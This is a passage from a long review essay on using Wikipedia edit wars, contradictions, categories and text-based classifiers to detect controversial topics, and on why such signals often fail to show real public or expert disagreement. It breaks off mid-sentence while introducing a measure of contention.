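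Researchers have mostly used these conversations to study whether editors argue constructively. De Kock and Vlachos tried to predict which disputes editors would take to a volunteer mediator. Their best model scored 0.29 on a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall, where guessing would score about 0.10. Given only the first half of each conversation, it scored 0.19. *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (2024) makes the same kind of prediction on Wikitactics, another collection of talk-page disputes, using features such as politeness and the tactics editors use against each other.

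Whether editors escalate a dispute is a poor indicator of whether a claim is contested. Editors may not know that mediation exists, or may not want the extra work. Of 2,520 archived mediation cases, 237 ended in success and 149 in failure. Mediators gave the other 2,134 a general closure, often because the editors had not discussed the matter enough beforehand. Editors can also argue politely and settle on a wording even when experts remain deeply divided.

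A request for comment, in which editors invite the wider community to discuss a dispute, is more useful in that the editor who opens it has to write down the question, and a neutral editor may later close it with a summary of the outcome. An assistant could read both the question and the summary. Im (2018) published *rfc.sql*, a dataset of 7,316 such requests from English Wikipedia. According to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, they date from 2011 to 2017, and neutral editors formally closed about 57% of them. About a third went stale, meaning that a bot removed the notice after 30 days with no resolution. In the rest, the participants agreed so clearly that they didn't need a formal closure.

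A request can go stale even when its subject is not contested. Im and colleagues interviewed ten of the editors who most often close requests, and found that some requests went stale because the opening question was unclear or deliberately biased. Others became too long and quarrelsome for anyone to read through, or were too obscure to interest outsiders. The team's model predicted which requests would go stale with 75.3% accuracy, but since only a third did, predicting that every request would be resolved would be right about 67% of the time. The subjects ranged from details of a celebrity's background to Wikipedia's own policies, so an assistant would have to discard many requests on subjects that no user would ask about.

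### A quarrel over wording and a split among sources

After finding the disputed claim, an assistant still needs to know whether reliable sources disagree about it or only Wikipedia editors do. The life of the composer Frédéric Chopin provides an example of each.

Suppose two editors keep reverting each other over whether to call Chopin "Polish" or "Polish-French". Both cite the same biographies and accept that he came from a village near Warsaw, had a French father and settled in Paris at 21. They disagree about which label best sums up these facts. Contropedia would give points to any links in the sentence, and the M score would rise if more editors joined in. An assistant could still answer a question about Chopin's nationality by stating the facts, without describing two camps of experts.

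Chopin's letters to his friend Tytus Woyciechowski in 1829 and 1830 mention kisses and dreams of kissing. The biographer Adam Zamoyski considers such language ordinary for Polish letters of the time and thinks it unlikely that the two men were lovers. Other scholars read the letters as evidence of homosexual feelings. The experts draw different conclusions from the same documents, and they would disagree even if no Wikipedia editor had ever reverted another over the letters. An assistant that gave only one reading would therefore misrepresent the scholarship.

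Sources can also conflict on a question that has an accepted answer. Chopin's baptismal record gives his birthday as 22 February 1810, but he and his family used 1 March, and most scholars now accept the later date. An assistant can give 1 March and mention the record if the user wants more detail.

Comparing the citations in the competing versions is one way to distinguish these cases automatically. If editors swap "Polish" for "Polish-French" and leave the citations alone, they are probably arguing over wording. If each side also replaces the other's citations, the sources may conflict. Yang and colleagues' DOI-tracking method could find some of these replacements.

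But citation changes can be a misleading sign of whether sources conflict. Sepehri Rad and Barbosa describe an edit that changed "Most scholars believe" to "Some scholars believe". An editor can make that change without altering any citation, even though it changes the article's account of how much experts disagree. Telling which version is right requires checking the sources. In other disputes, an editor may remove a citation because the publication is unreliable, even though all the reliable sources agree.

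### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

Another approach is to look for statements in Wikipedia that contradict each other instead of disputes between editors. For *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) started from the tags that editors use to mark inconsistent content. They checked 261 tags and found that only 130 were valid. From these they wrote 253 test items, each with a question, two contradictory passages and the answer that each passage supports. In one item, the passages disagree about whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. In 92 items the contradiction is implicit, so the reader has to make an inference to notice it. For instance, one passage about the sinking of the *Lusitania* gives the number of people aboard and the number who died, and the reader has to subtract to get a number of survivors to compare with the other passage's.

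*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common contradictions are in English Wikipedia, tagged or not. The researchers took a random sample of 700 facts from the November 2024 version and checked them with CLAIRE, a system that uses a language model to search the rest of the encyclopedia for passages that contradict a given fact. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of those. The researchers conclude that at least 3.3% of facts, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points, contradict another statement in Wikipedia. The true share may be higher, because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

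They also built a test set called WikiCollide, which contains 955 facts from articles that editors consider especially important. People judged 331 of the facts (35%) inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia. This rate is far above that of the random sample because the researchers selected facts likely to be contradicted.

Most of these contradictions have little to do with controversy. Numbers account for 55% of them, and in 23% of all cases the numbers differ by only one unit, such as a year. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave the age of his colleague Lúcio Costa as 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article gives a birth date that would make him 34, so one of the two articles is wrong. A few of the numerical ones may reflect real uncertainty. The article on Egyptian hieroglyphs dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC, while another article dates it to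 about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th. A third says it could be from either century.

| Type of contradiction | Share of the 331 |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 54.7% |
| Logical conflict between statements | 17.5% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Identity of a person, organisation or place | 6.0% |
| Categories | 2.1% |
| Locations | 1.2% |

Language models did not identify these contradictions reliably. On the WikiCollide test set, CLAIRE, using the 2024 model GPT-4o, had an AUC of 0.75 and was right about 69% of the time. Hou and colleagues found a strong tendency to raise false alarms. When asked to look for a contradiction between two passages, GPT-4 found and reasonably explained about 88% of the real ones. But after the researchers edited the passages to agree, it judged only 44% of the pairs free of conflict and wrongly reported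 contradictions in the rest. If one pair in ten conflicted, only about 15% of its warnings would be correct. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

For now, such a system may be more useful to editors, who can check a warning before correcting the article, than to an assistant, which has to answer at once. In a trial by Semnani and colleagues, eight experienced Wikipedia editors identified about 65% more inconsistencies in the same time with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.

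A better model would not solve the main problem, which is that a contradiction and a contested question are different things. Semnani and colleagues count it as an error when CLAIRE flags two people's differing beliefs, or scholars' differing interpretations, as a contradiction. That is sensible for finding mistakes in an encyclopedia, but Wikipedia's neutrality policy tells editors to attribute opinions to the people who hold them, so a well-written article on a contested subject may contain no contradictions. An article can report both readings of Chopin's letters without contradicting itself, because "Zamoyski thinks it unlikely" and "other scholars disagree" are both true. To find these disagreements, an assistant has to look for conflicting attributed views and then check how much support each has among reliable sources.

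## Matching a web page or search query to scored Wikipedia articles

A question to an AI assistant has no edit history, so the assistant has to find Wikipedia articles on the same subject and use their controversy scores. Researchers who study search engines first tried this with web pages. In *Detecting Controversy on the Web* (2013), Dori-Hacohen and Allan proposed warning readers when a page gives only one of several perspectives on a controversial issue. One of their examples is a convincing website that promotes the Issels treatment as an immunotherapy for cancer. The American Cancer Society considers the treatment unproven and possibly harmful, but a reader would not learn of the dispute from the site.

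Dori-Hacohen and Allan's method assumes that a web page is controversial if the Wikipedia articles closest to it in subject are controversial. In the 2013 version, people labelled the articles by hand. In 2015, *Automated Controversy Detection on the Web* replaced those labels with scores computed from Wikipedia's records, so that a program could classify a page without human help.

### From a web page to a verdict

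Suppose a web page argues that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The program counts the words on the page, ignores very common ones such as "the", and keeps the ten most frequent, which might include "vaccine", "measles" and "autism". It then searches Wikipedia for these ten words using a commercial search engine. The articles that come back are the page's neighbours. The researchers tried every number of neighbours from 1 to 20, as well as all the results.

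Each neighbour has three scores:

- The D score is 1 if the article's talk page has a dispute tag and −1 if it has none.
- The C score, between 0 and 1, comes from a later version of Kittur's method, which uses statistics about the article and its talk page.
- The M score measures mutual reverts, weighted by the editors' experience.

The program then takes either the highest or the average of the neighbours' D, C and M scores, giving the page one score of each type. It compares each score with a threshold to get a yes or a no. The verdict can depend on one of these answers or on a vote. The researchers tried requiring a yes from at least one score, at least two, or all three. They also tried accepting either a dispute tag alone or C and M together.

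If one of eight neighbours has an M score of 4 million and the others have zero, the highest score is 4 million and the average is 500,000, so the choice between them matters a great deal. Taking the highest can catch a dispute that editors have confined to one article, but a single irrelevant neighbour can also get an uncontroversial page flagged. A high threshold reduces that risk. The most accurate version took the highest M score among eight neighbours and flagged the page only if that score exceeded 2.85 million. Sumi and colleagues had used a cut-off of 1,000 to classify the articles themselves.

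### How often the verdict was right

To build a test, Dori-Hacohen and Allan started from 41 Wikipedia articles, ranging from the clearly controversial, such as "Abortion", to the clearly uncontroversial, such as "Mary Poppins". They searched the web for each title and kept 377 pages. Annotators rated how controversial each page's topic was on a four-point scale, and the researchers averaged their ratings. More than one annotator rated 344 of the pages, and the annotators all agreed on 65% of those. The researchers used 248 pages to choose the settings and tested them on the other 129, of which 49 were controversial.

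| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels on the neighbours (2013) | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| M score | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| C score | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Majority vote of the three scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| D score | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Calling no page controversial | 0.62 | none flagged | 0 |
| Flagging pages that express opinions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

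These figures mean that the M version found 31 of the 49 controversial pages, missed 18 and wrongly flagged another 18. Its 36 errors are a modest improvement, for such a complex method, on the 49 that a program would make if it never flagged anything. The last row supports the earlier point that strong feeling is a poor guide to controversy, because a program that looked for opinions found them on about 90% of the pages.

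M made only one more error than the version that used human labels. But annotators had labelled only a fifth of the neighbouring articles, so the comparison does not show that M is as good as a complete set of human judgements. The result suggests that better article scores alone might not have helped much, because the matching was also weak.

To check the matching, annotators picked the best fit for each page from up to ten neighbouring Wikipedia articles. The program scored 1 if that article was the top search result, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third and so on, and 0 if nothing fitted. The average score, called the mean reciprocal rank, was 0.54, slightly higher than the 0.50 the program would have scored by always putting the best article second. The top result was usually on topic, but relevance fell quickly further down the list. The best version of the method used eight results.

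Dispute tags did badly because they are so rare that the absence of one is almost no evidence that an article is undisputed. Only 0.03% of Wikipedia articles had a tag on the talk page, as did 165 of the 8,755 neighbouring articles.

The test was also easier than ordinary use. Every page came from a search for the title of a Wikipedia article, and the researchers dropped pages for which they found no neighbours. They acknowledge that the method can't detect a controversy Wikipedia doesn't cover. They also split the pages on about half of the 41 subjects between the training and test sets, so some test pages were about subjects already used to set the thresholds.

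### When editors fight on a different article

Even an article that matches perfectly can have a misleadingly low score. *Improving Automated Controversy Detection on the Web* (Jang and Allan, 2016) reports an M score of 4,102,593 for the article "Abortion", while "Abortion in China", "Abortion in England" and "Abortion in the US" all scored zero. Abortion is controversial in the United States, but editors had carried on the general argument at the main article and had no reason to repeat it on the others.

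Jang and Allan's solution was to let a little-edited article borrow from related articles with longer histories. Their program finds relatives by comparing titles. "Abortion in China" begins with the whole title "Abortion", so the program treats it as a subtopic, provided that at least one of the two articles links to the other. Articles with the same parent can also count as relatives. The new score is a weighted average:

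new score of article i = Σ (score of j × r_j) / Σ r_j

The sums cover each related article j that has more revisions than article i, and r_j is article j's number of revisions. For example, "Same-sex marriage in Sweden" had 306 revisions, so its new score uses the scores of "Same-sex marriage" (15,715 revisions), "Same-sex marriage in United States" (11,325) and "Same-sex marriage in California" (1,183). The main article gets about 56% of the weight, the American article 40% and the Californian one 4%. The German and Romanian articles contribute nothing because they had fewer revisions than the Swedish one (5 and 1).

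This step raised the M score of "Abortion in China" from zero to about 2.1 million and that of "Abortion in the US" to about 3 million. But the program can also apply a score too broadly. "Global warming potential", a standard measure of how much heat a gas traps, begins with the title "Global warming", so it could receive that fiercely disputed article's score even though people aren't fighting about the measure.

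The other repair was to the search, because the ten most frequent words on a long page can come from several subjects and produce a muddled query. Jang and Allan's program divides the page wherever the vocabulary changes sharply and writes a separate query for each part, using the three most frequent words on the whole page and the seven most frequent in that part. It then favours articles that rank near the top for one part or reasonably well for many.

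On 303 of the annotated web pages, the original method had an accuracy of 0.75. Dividing the page did not change this, borrowing scores from related articles raised it to 0.79, and doing both raised it to 0.80. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from correcting the scores of quiet articles. It required borrowing between articles with the same parent, since accuracy stayed at 0.75 when scores were borrowed only from broader or narrower topics. Jang and Allan could find related articles by title for just 5% of Wikipedia articles, so a better way of finding them might improve accuracy further.

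An alternative is to use the links between articles. Dori-Hacohen, Jensen and Allan, in *Controversy Detection in Wikipedia Using Collective Classification* (2016), judged whether an article was controversial partly by the articles it links to and those that link to it, a technique called collective classification. They first trained a classifier on ten statistics from each article's edit history, such as the number of revisions and the share of anonymous editors. They then applied it to the linked articles and summarised the results, for instance as the average probability that a linked article was controversial. A final classifier used both this summary and the article's own statistics.

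They tested the technique on 1,926 articles from the web-page study and on the 480 articles from Sepehri Rad and Barbosa's comparison. With only the article's own statistics, the AUC was 0.69 on the larger set and 0.78 on the smaller one. Including up to 300 linked articles in each direction raised the AUC to 0.80 and 0.84. Surprisingly, the linked articles alone gave an AUC of 0.79 on both sets, so they were a better guide than the article's own edit history.

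The choice of linked articles mattered only when few were used. With ten in each direction, the most similar articles gave an AUC of 0.76 on the larger set, compared with 0.72 for random ones. With 300, random articles did almost as well as similar ones. Controversial articles evidently cluster, which helps an assistant when the relevant article is new or little edited. But a plain factual article that links to many disputed ones will also look more controversial than it is.

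### Recognising controversy from words alone

All these methods search Wikipedia for every page they judge, which is slow and can return the wrong articles. Jang, Foley and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Approaches to Controversy Detection* (2016), tried to avoid the search by learning which words are typical of controversial texts. Their model compares how often each word occurs in a set of controversial texts with how often it occurs in texts generally. The score of a page is:

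score = Σ log [(λ P(w|C) + (1 − λ) P(w|G)) / P(w|G)]

The sum covers the words w on the page. P(w|C) is the word's share of all the words in the controversial texts, P(w|G) is its share in the general collection, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the controversial texts get. Including the general collection in the top line keeps the page's probability from falling to zero when one of its words is missing from the controversial texts.

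In an invented example with λ at 0.5, the word "rights" occurs 4 times per 1,000 words in the controversial texts and once per 1,000 in text generally. The fraction is (2 + 0.5) / 1 = 2.5, and its natural logarithm adds 0.92 to the score. The word "recipe" never occurs in the controversial texts and occurs once per 1,000 words in text generally. Its fraction is 0.5, so it subtracts 0.69. The program flags the page if the total exceeds a threshold.

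The model needs a set of controversial texts to learn from, and the researchers compared two ways of choosing them. One was to take the introductions of the Wikipedia articles with the highest controversy scores, and the other was to search those introductions for a single word. They got the second idea from Peter Cramer, who had studied how news reports use words such as "controversy", "dispute", "scandal" and "saga", and argued that such reporting helps create controversies as well as describe them. The comparison used the same 303 web pages.

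| How the program scores a page | AUC |
|---|---|
| M scores of matched articles | 0.733 |
| C scores of matched articles | 0.743 |
| Words typical of articles with high M scores | 0.801 |
| Words typical of articles with high C scores | 0.835 |
| Words typical of articles retrieved with "controversy" | 0.856 |

The same M scores were more useful for choosing training texts than for scoring matched articles, so part of the original method's weakness came from how it applied the scores to a web page. But a search for one word did at least as well without any edit history. If the aim is only to tell whether a web page is about a controversial subject, edit history seems to add little to the text of the Wikipedia articles.

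Edit history may still be useful. The difference between 0.835 and 0.856 is small for a sample of 303 pages. The researchers also tried several words on those same pages, so the best word's lead may be partly luck. "Dispute" gave an AUC of 0.740 and "scandal" 0.721, while "saga" was no better than guessing. The researchers didn't report results for the word model combined with edit-history scores, which would have directly tested whether reverts add anything. The word model's accuracy was 0.78, slightly below the 0.80 that Jang and Allan achieved by repairing the matching method.

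The result also depended on Wikipedia's text. The researchers repeated the approach with five other collections, one of general web pages and four of news, and the AUC fell to between 0.71 and 0.75. This is a little odd, since Cramer's idea was about news. The reason may be that Wikipedia articles describe disputes explicitly, whereas journalists may use the word "controversy" for something people forget within a week.

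A word model also discards information that an assistant might need. A high word score shows that a page resembles other texts about controversies, but not who disagrees or whether they disagree about the claim on that page. Unlike an M score, it can't be traced to particular reverts.

### Later detectors that read the text

*Improved and Robust Controversy Detection in General Web Pages Using Semantic Approaches* (Linmans, van de Velde and Kanoulas, 2018) replaced word counts with neural networks, which can recognise that different words have similar meanings. The researchers started from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and followed links up to two steps from each article, including links to outside websites. They labelled every page they reached as controversial. For the non-controversial pages, they started from random Wikipedia articles. This gave them 23,703 training pages without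 human annotation, though some labels must be wrong, since a controversial article can link to an ordinary page.

On the human-labelled web pages from the earlier studies, the best network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words, had an AUC of 0.835, compared with 0.780 for Jang and Allan's repaired matching method. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were nearly equal, at 0.718 and 0.714. The network found more of the controversial pages (84% against 72%), but a smaller share of the pages it flagged were controversial (63% against 71%). Jang and Allan's method, which still relied on edit histories, was therefore competitive with a network that read the whole page.

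To measure how quickly a detector goes out of date, Linmans and colleagues also trained their models on Wikipedia data from 2009 and tested them on pages gathered in 2018. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies found 19% of the controversial pages, compared with 69% when trained on 2018 data. The best network's recall on this test fell from 82% to 56%. Precision hardly changed, or even rose, so the outdated models mainly missed new controversies and seldom raised extra false alarms. The labels for this test came from the linking rule, not from people, but the fall in recall is too large to ignore. Such a detector would need regular retraining, just as M scores would need recomputing.

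Sznajder, Gera and colleagues (2019), in *Controversy in Context*, collected sentences from elsewhere in Wikipedia that link to an article, and hid the words of the link. They did not use the article's own text or edit history. A classifier estimated from the rest of each sentence whether the hidden subject was controversial, and the subject's score was the average over all its sentences. The most useful words included "sexual", "movement", "religious" and "rights", as well as "that", which often introduces a claim.

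On the 480 articles from the 2012 comparison, the best version of Sznajder and colleagues' method was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 84% for the structure classifier and 74% for collective classification. The comparison slightly favours the newer method because they labelled the higher-scoring half of the subjects as controversial, knowing that exactly half were. An assistant would not know the proportion in advance.

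A classifier like this could succeed just by learning that religion and sex are often controversial. To check, the researchers left one category at a time, such as religion or science, out of the training data and tested the classifier on it. Accuracy on the 480 subjects fell only from 86.5% to 85.6%, but on a newer and larger set it fell from 84% to 78%. The classifier had learned something about how people write about disputed subjects in general, but part of its success depended on the topic.

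Sznajder and colleagues also asked at least ten people whether each of 3,561 subjects with protected Wikipedia pages was a topic people were likely to argue about. For 1,182 subjects, a third of the total, no rater said yes. Many of these pages presumably needed protection only because of vandalism. The best classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the share of raters who said yes, so it could distinguish degrees of controversy as well as the extremes.

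Both of these text-based detectors can judge a new subject without an edit history, but they learned from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which editors compile partly from their experience of edit wars. Editor disagreement therefore still influences the results, but through the training labels instead of the score, which makes its influence harder to see.

### Estimating the controversy of a search query

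A search query is closer than a web page to what an assistant receives, but it has far fewer words to match. One way to handle this is to match the query to a broad subject instead of a single article. *Document Controversy Classification Based on the Wikipedia Category Structure* (Jankowski-Lorek and Zieliński, 2015) estimates how controversial a subject is using the categories into which Wikipedia's editors sort articles. Its classifier, trained on Kittur's statistics, labeled 23,103 of 4.6 million articles controversial, or 0.5%. A category's score is the average of the classifier's scores for its articles. A new article can then get a score from its categories before editors have had time to dispute it.

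To test this, they predicted the status of 1,399,303 articles from their categories alone. The classifier had flagged 6,926 of them based on their own histories. The category scores recovered 92% of those and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the rest. Because the classifier had flagged so few articles, this amounts to about 6,400 correct warnings and 143,000 false ones, so only 4% of the warnings agreed with the classifier. Some of the 143,000 may be contested subjects that editors haven't fought over, which the method was meant to find, but a tenth of Wikipedia is unlikely to be contested.

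Zielinski, Nielek and colleagues (2018), in *Computing controversy*, extended this work to search queries. They classified Wikipedia's articles and categories as controversial or not, and used the results to estimate how controversial a query is. A search engine could then alert users that a subject is disputed and explain the controversy. Their method is the closest precedent for the controversy detectors researchers have since built for questions put to language models.

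Their estimate does not depend on how the search engine retrieves or ranks its results, and Wikipedia's categories are the same for everyone. This is an advantage over the method of Dori-Hacohen and Allan, which relies on a commercial search engine to choose the neighbours. Search engines may tailor results to what a user already believes, so a detector limited to those results could miss the views that the user never sees.

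The categories can still mislead. In the 2015 study, the most controversial category in English Wikipedia was "G8 nations", with an average score of 0.998 out of 1, and the official statistical regions of the United Kingdom came fifth. Canada is a G8 nation, so a detector that used these category scores could treat a question about Canada's capital as one of the most disputed subjects in the encyclopedia.

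## Edit wars without a contested question, and contested questions without edit wars

Even when an assistant finds the right Wikipedia article and computes its M score correctly, the score measures only disagreement among editors, and the public and experts may not disagree at all. The best place to check for this mismatch is the top of the rankings, where the M score is most reliable.

*The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* ranks articles by M score in ten language editions, using data from March 2010. These were the top tens in the four large Western European editions:

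| English | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | Croatia | Ségolène Royal | Chile |
| Anarchism | Scientology | Unidentified flying object | Club América |
| Muhammad | 9/11 conspiracy theories | Jehovah's Witnesses | Opus Dei |
| List of WWE employees | Fraternities | Jesus | Athletic Bilbao |
| Global warming | Homeopathy | Sigmund Freud | Andrés Manuel López Obrador |
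| Circumcision | Adolf Hitler | September 11 attacks | Newell's Old Boys |
| United States | Jesus | Muhammad al-Durrah incident | FC Barcelona |
| Jesus | Hugo Chávez | Islamophobia | Homeopathy |
| Race and intelligence | Minimum wage | God in Christianity | Augusto Pinochet |
| Christianity | Rudolf Steiner | Nuclear power debate | Alianza Lima |

Many of these subjects, such as circumcision, nuclear power and the minimum wage, divide the public as well as editors. But the list of employees of WWE, which stages wrestling matches with scripted results, ranked above global warming. Five of the ten Spanish articles are about football clubs.

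The researchers also sorted the top 100 articles in each of the ten editions by subject. Politics made up 25% of the 1,000 articles, places 17% and religion 15%, while sport made up 6%. So most of the top articles are on subjects that people often argue about. But an article's place on the list is weak evidence that any particular question about its subject is contested. For example, most questions about Chile, which heads the Spanish list, have one answer.

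The rankings also differ greatly between languages. Of the 100 most disputed English articles, 67 were not in the German, French or Spanish top 100, and 88 of the Spanish articles were not in the other three lists. Only "Homeopathy" and "Jesus" were in all four. The researchers also compared this group of languages with a group of Czech, Hungarian and Romanian and a group of Arabic, Persian and Hebrew. Seven articles appeared in all three groups: Israel, Adolf Hitler, the Holocaust, God, atheism, Europe and evolution. The true overlap is probably larger, because the researchers matched articles by title and missed similar subjects with different titles.

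Editors of smaller editions tended to fight about places close to home. In the Japanese edition, the most disputed articles about places were all on educational institutions in Japan. An assistant that used only English scores would apply the disputes of English Wikipedia's editors to users everywhere. If it used the edition in the user's language instead, it would often depend on fewer editors, whose personal arguments affect the scores more.

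### Trivial quarrels, loyalties and settled science

Wikipedia's editors keep a humorous list of their most trivial edit wars, titled "Lamest edit wars", and many of the entries are about nationality. According to the list, editors fought for years over whether the Bee Gees were British, Australian or Manx, and someone eventually left a note in the article asking people not to fill in the group's origin. An argument over whether the physicist James Clerk Maxwell was Scottish or British ran to more than 27,000 words. An assistant can answer such questions by saying where the people were born and lived, without presenting two sides.

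A trivial quarrel can look like a conflict between sources. Hungarians and Slovaks both claim Ányos Jedlik, a pioneer of the electric motor, as their own. At one point editors had collected 16 citations for the Hungarian side and 4 for the Slovak side. A program that compared citations to find real conflicts between sources could easily have flagged this quarrel.

The M score excludes some of these wars. In September 2007, two editors fought over whether P. G. Wodehouse was an English or a British writer. If nobody else joined in, their war added nothing to the score, because the formula drops the top pair of editors.

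Other articles score high because fans are loyal to a team or a form of entertainment. Fans of rival football clubs disagree about which club is better, so in a sense those articles do cover a contested question. But most questions about a club are about its players, results or history, and an assistant should simply answer them.

The edit wars over wrestling, by contrast, were largely about how an encyclopedia should describe scripted events. Cullen328 (2018), in *Wrestling with Wikipedia and reality*, explains that the industry has traditionally presented its scripted matches as real contests, and that this attitude influenced Wikipedia's articles. Inexperienced but passionate editors fought so much that in June 2018 the community placed the whole subject under special sanctions, as it had done with the Syrian civil war. Despite these edit wars, an AI assistant needs to give only one answer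 when a user asks whether the results are scripted.

Popular subjects can also remain in dispute because new editors keep arriving. *Value production in a collaborative environment* (Yasseri and Kertész, 2012) describes a simulation in which each editor has an opinion between 0 and 1, and the article has a position on the same scale. If the article is too far from an editor's opinion, the editor changes the article. Otherwise, the editor's opinion moves towards the article's position.

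With a fixed group of editors, the article always settled down eventually. The researchers let newcomers with random opinions replace editors at different rates. Slow replacement produced long periods of peace, while fast replacement produced permanent war, although the newcomers' opinions were equally varied in both cases. Real editors are more complicated, but the simulation suggests that a high M score can come from a steady supply of newcomers as well as from a deep division of opinion.

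Settled science is the hardest case, because many people outside Wikipedia disagree about it. "Homeopathy", the article on treating illness with extremely diluted substances, was in the top 100 of all four Western European editions, although medical research has not shown that the treatment works better than a placebo. Wilson and Likens (2015), in *Content Volatility of Scientific Topics in Wikipedia*, compared the edit histories of seven science articles from June 2003 to July 2012. They considered acid rain, global warming and evolution politically controversial but scientifically settled, and chose the other four as uncontroversial.

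| Article | Edits per day | Words changed per day with edits | Page views per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 1.9 | 111 | 15,549 |
| Evolution | 1.3 | 142 | 6,260 |
| Acid rain | 0.5 | 36 | 2,954 |
| General relativity | 0.4 | 20 | 2,060 |
| Continental drift | 0.3 | 24 | 1,335 |
| Heliocentrism | 0.3 | 25 | 1,026 |
| Standard model of physics | 0.2 | 9 | 1,202 |

The three politically controversial articles had more edits, and larger ones, than any of the others. They also had more readers, which could account for some of the difference. The counts include vandalism, such as a change in the acid rain article from "research continued" to "research on elfs continued", which lasted more than seven hours. But global warming still ranked fifth in English by M score, which filters out most vandalism, so editors were also fighting over a subject on which scientists largely agree.

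### Disputes that leave few reverts

A low M score can be as misleading as a high one, because an article can't have many mutual reverts if few people edit it. This is one reason "Abortion in China" had a score of zero. The problem is greater in smaller editions. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker and Al Sawadi, 2026) compared 80 English articles, half of them on controversial topics, with 20 Arabic ones. Between January 2021 and March 2025, the Arabic articles had less editing, fewer reverts and less active debate on their talk pages. Twenty articles is a small sample, and the lower figures do not mean that Arabic speakers disagree less.

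Wikipedia's measures against edit warring also reduce the number of reverts. *What did Elon change?* points out that articles on controversial topics are more likely to have edit protection. Administrators can also ban individual editors from a whole topic, which stops them from reverting there without changing their minds. *Wikipedia's open secret*, an essay by the Wikipedia editor Your Friendly Neighborhood Sociologist, notes that these bans are often "broadly construed" and that many of the topics are entire peoples or regions.

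Editing restrictions weaken the earlier suggestion that an assistant should look at the recent growth of M instead of its total. While only administrators can edit an article, ordinary editors can't revert each other, so M stops growing and the article looks as if its editors had reached a consensus. Jimmy Wales was still objecting to the wording of the Gaza genocide article a month after it had been restricted in this way.

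Editors can also end a war with a compromise that leaves the underlying question open. For example, they titled the article about the Israeli operation that freed four hostages from Gaza "Nuseirat rescue and massacre". According to the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *Et tu, Wikipedia?*, a decision barred any change to the title until at least August 2026. Representatives of two Jewish organisations objected that the title was misleading or not neutral, and one of them called the casualty figures deeply contested.

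Good neutral writing can have the same effect. If an article attributes each view to the people who hold it, neither side has much reason to revert. Editors could describe both readings of Chopin's letters and then leave the passage alone for years, while biographers continued to disagree. The M score would miss this dispute because Wikipedia's neutrality policy had worked, but a program that read the article's text could find it.

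### Who the editors are

Wikipedia editors don't resemble the public, which makes their disagreements weaker evidence of public disagreement. Baker and Al Sawadi examined 800 cases of an active editor working on an article. In 14.2% of them, the editor publicly identified as female, though the true share could be higher because some women may not have stated their gender. Where location data were available, 67.9% of the cases involved editors in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan.

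Yasseri and Kertész report an earlier estimate of where editors live, based on the time of day they edit. The researchers measured the daily pattern of editing in languages spoken mainly in one time zone, such as Hungarian and Italian, then looked for the mixture of time zones that best reproduced the pattern in each international edition. North Americans made only about half of the contributions to English Wikipedia. A large share of the contributions to Persian Wikipedia came from Western regions, so a dispute on that edition may partly reflect the views of Persian speakers living abroad.

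Editors in one language may also agree because they belong to the same side of a conflict. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) describes a study by Oeberst and colleagues of articles on 35 conflicts between groups. In every edition, the articles favored the home side, blaming it less and describing its conduct less harshly than its opponents'. A program that looked for reverts within one edition could miss such a dispute, since the people who disagree are editing different language editions.

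*Framing War Across Languages* cites research by Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, who found that the concentration of power among Croatian Wikipedia's administrators allowed nationalist revisions of history to persist. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) describes the people who took control as far-right editors. Power was less concentrated in the Serbian edition, whose language is very similar, and it did not have the same problem. If administrators can drive out opponents, an article may have few reverts because only one side is left to edit it.

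Organised groups also try to influence articles. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, alleged in *Editing for Hate* that editors had run a years-long campaign to slant articles about Israel. According to JNS's *ADL report finds clear evidence of anti-Israel bias among Wikipedia editors*, the ADL identified about 30 editors who were more than twice as active as other editors and communicated with each other 18 times as much as other groups did. Frequent contact is consistent with a coordinated campaign, but people who work on the same articles also have ordinary reasons to talk to each other.

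The ADL is itself a party to the dispute. JNS's *Wikipedia bans 8 editors, 6 of them anti-Israel* reports that Wikipedia's editors had declared it an unreliable source on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. It also reports that another group, Tech for Palestine, had tried to alter more than a hundred Wikipedia articles before others discovered the effort.

In an October 2026 follow-up, the ADL concluded that 19 active accounts were still influencing how Wikipedia presented Israel and Hamas, and that biased editing had "gone quiet, not away", according to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026). ADL's *Damage Done* (2026) adds that nobody had reviewed the work of editors Wikipedia had banned. If the ADL is right, reverts could fall while slanted text remained in the articles.

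Recruitment can also increase the amount of fighting. In June 2026, editors indefinitely banned Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who has long accused it of left-wing bias. They had concluded that he was calling on followers elsewhere to influence Wikipedia's content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*. Sanger denies this, according to Bandler's *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting 'anti-bias initiative'* (2026). Whether or not he did, a few hundred recruits could greatly raise an article's M score without any change in public opinion.

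### Controversial to whom?

Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017), in *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, argue that no topic is simply controversial or uncontroversial, because the answer depends on the population. They measure *contention*, the chance that two people chosen at random from a stated population hold conflicting views. If everyone holds exactly one view and all the views conflict, the formula is:

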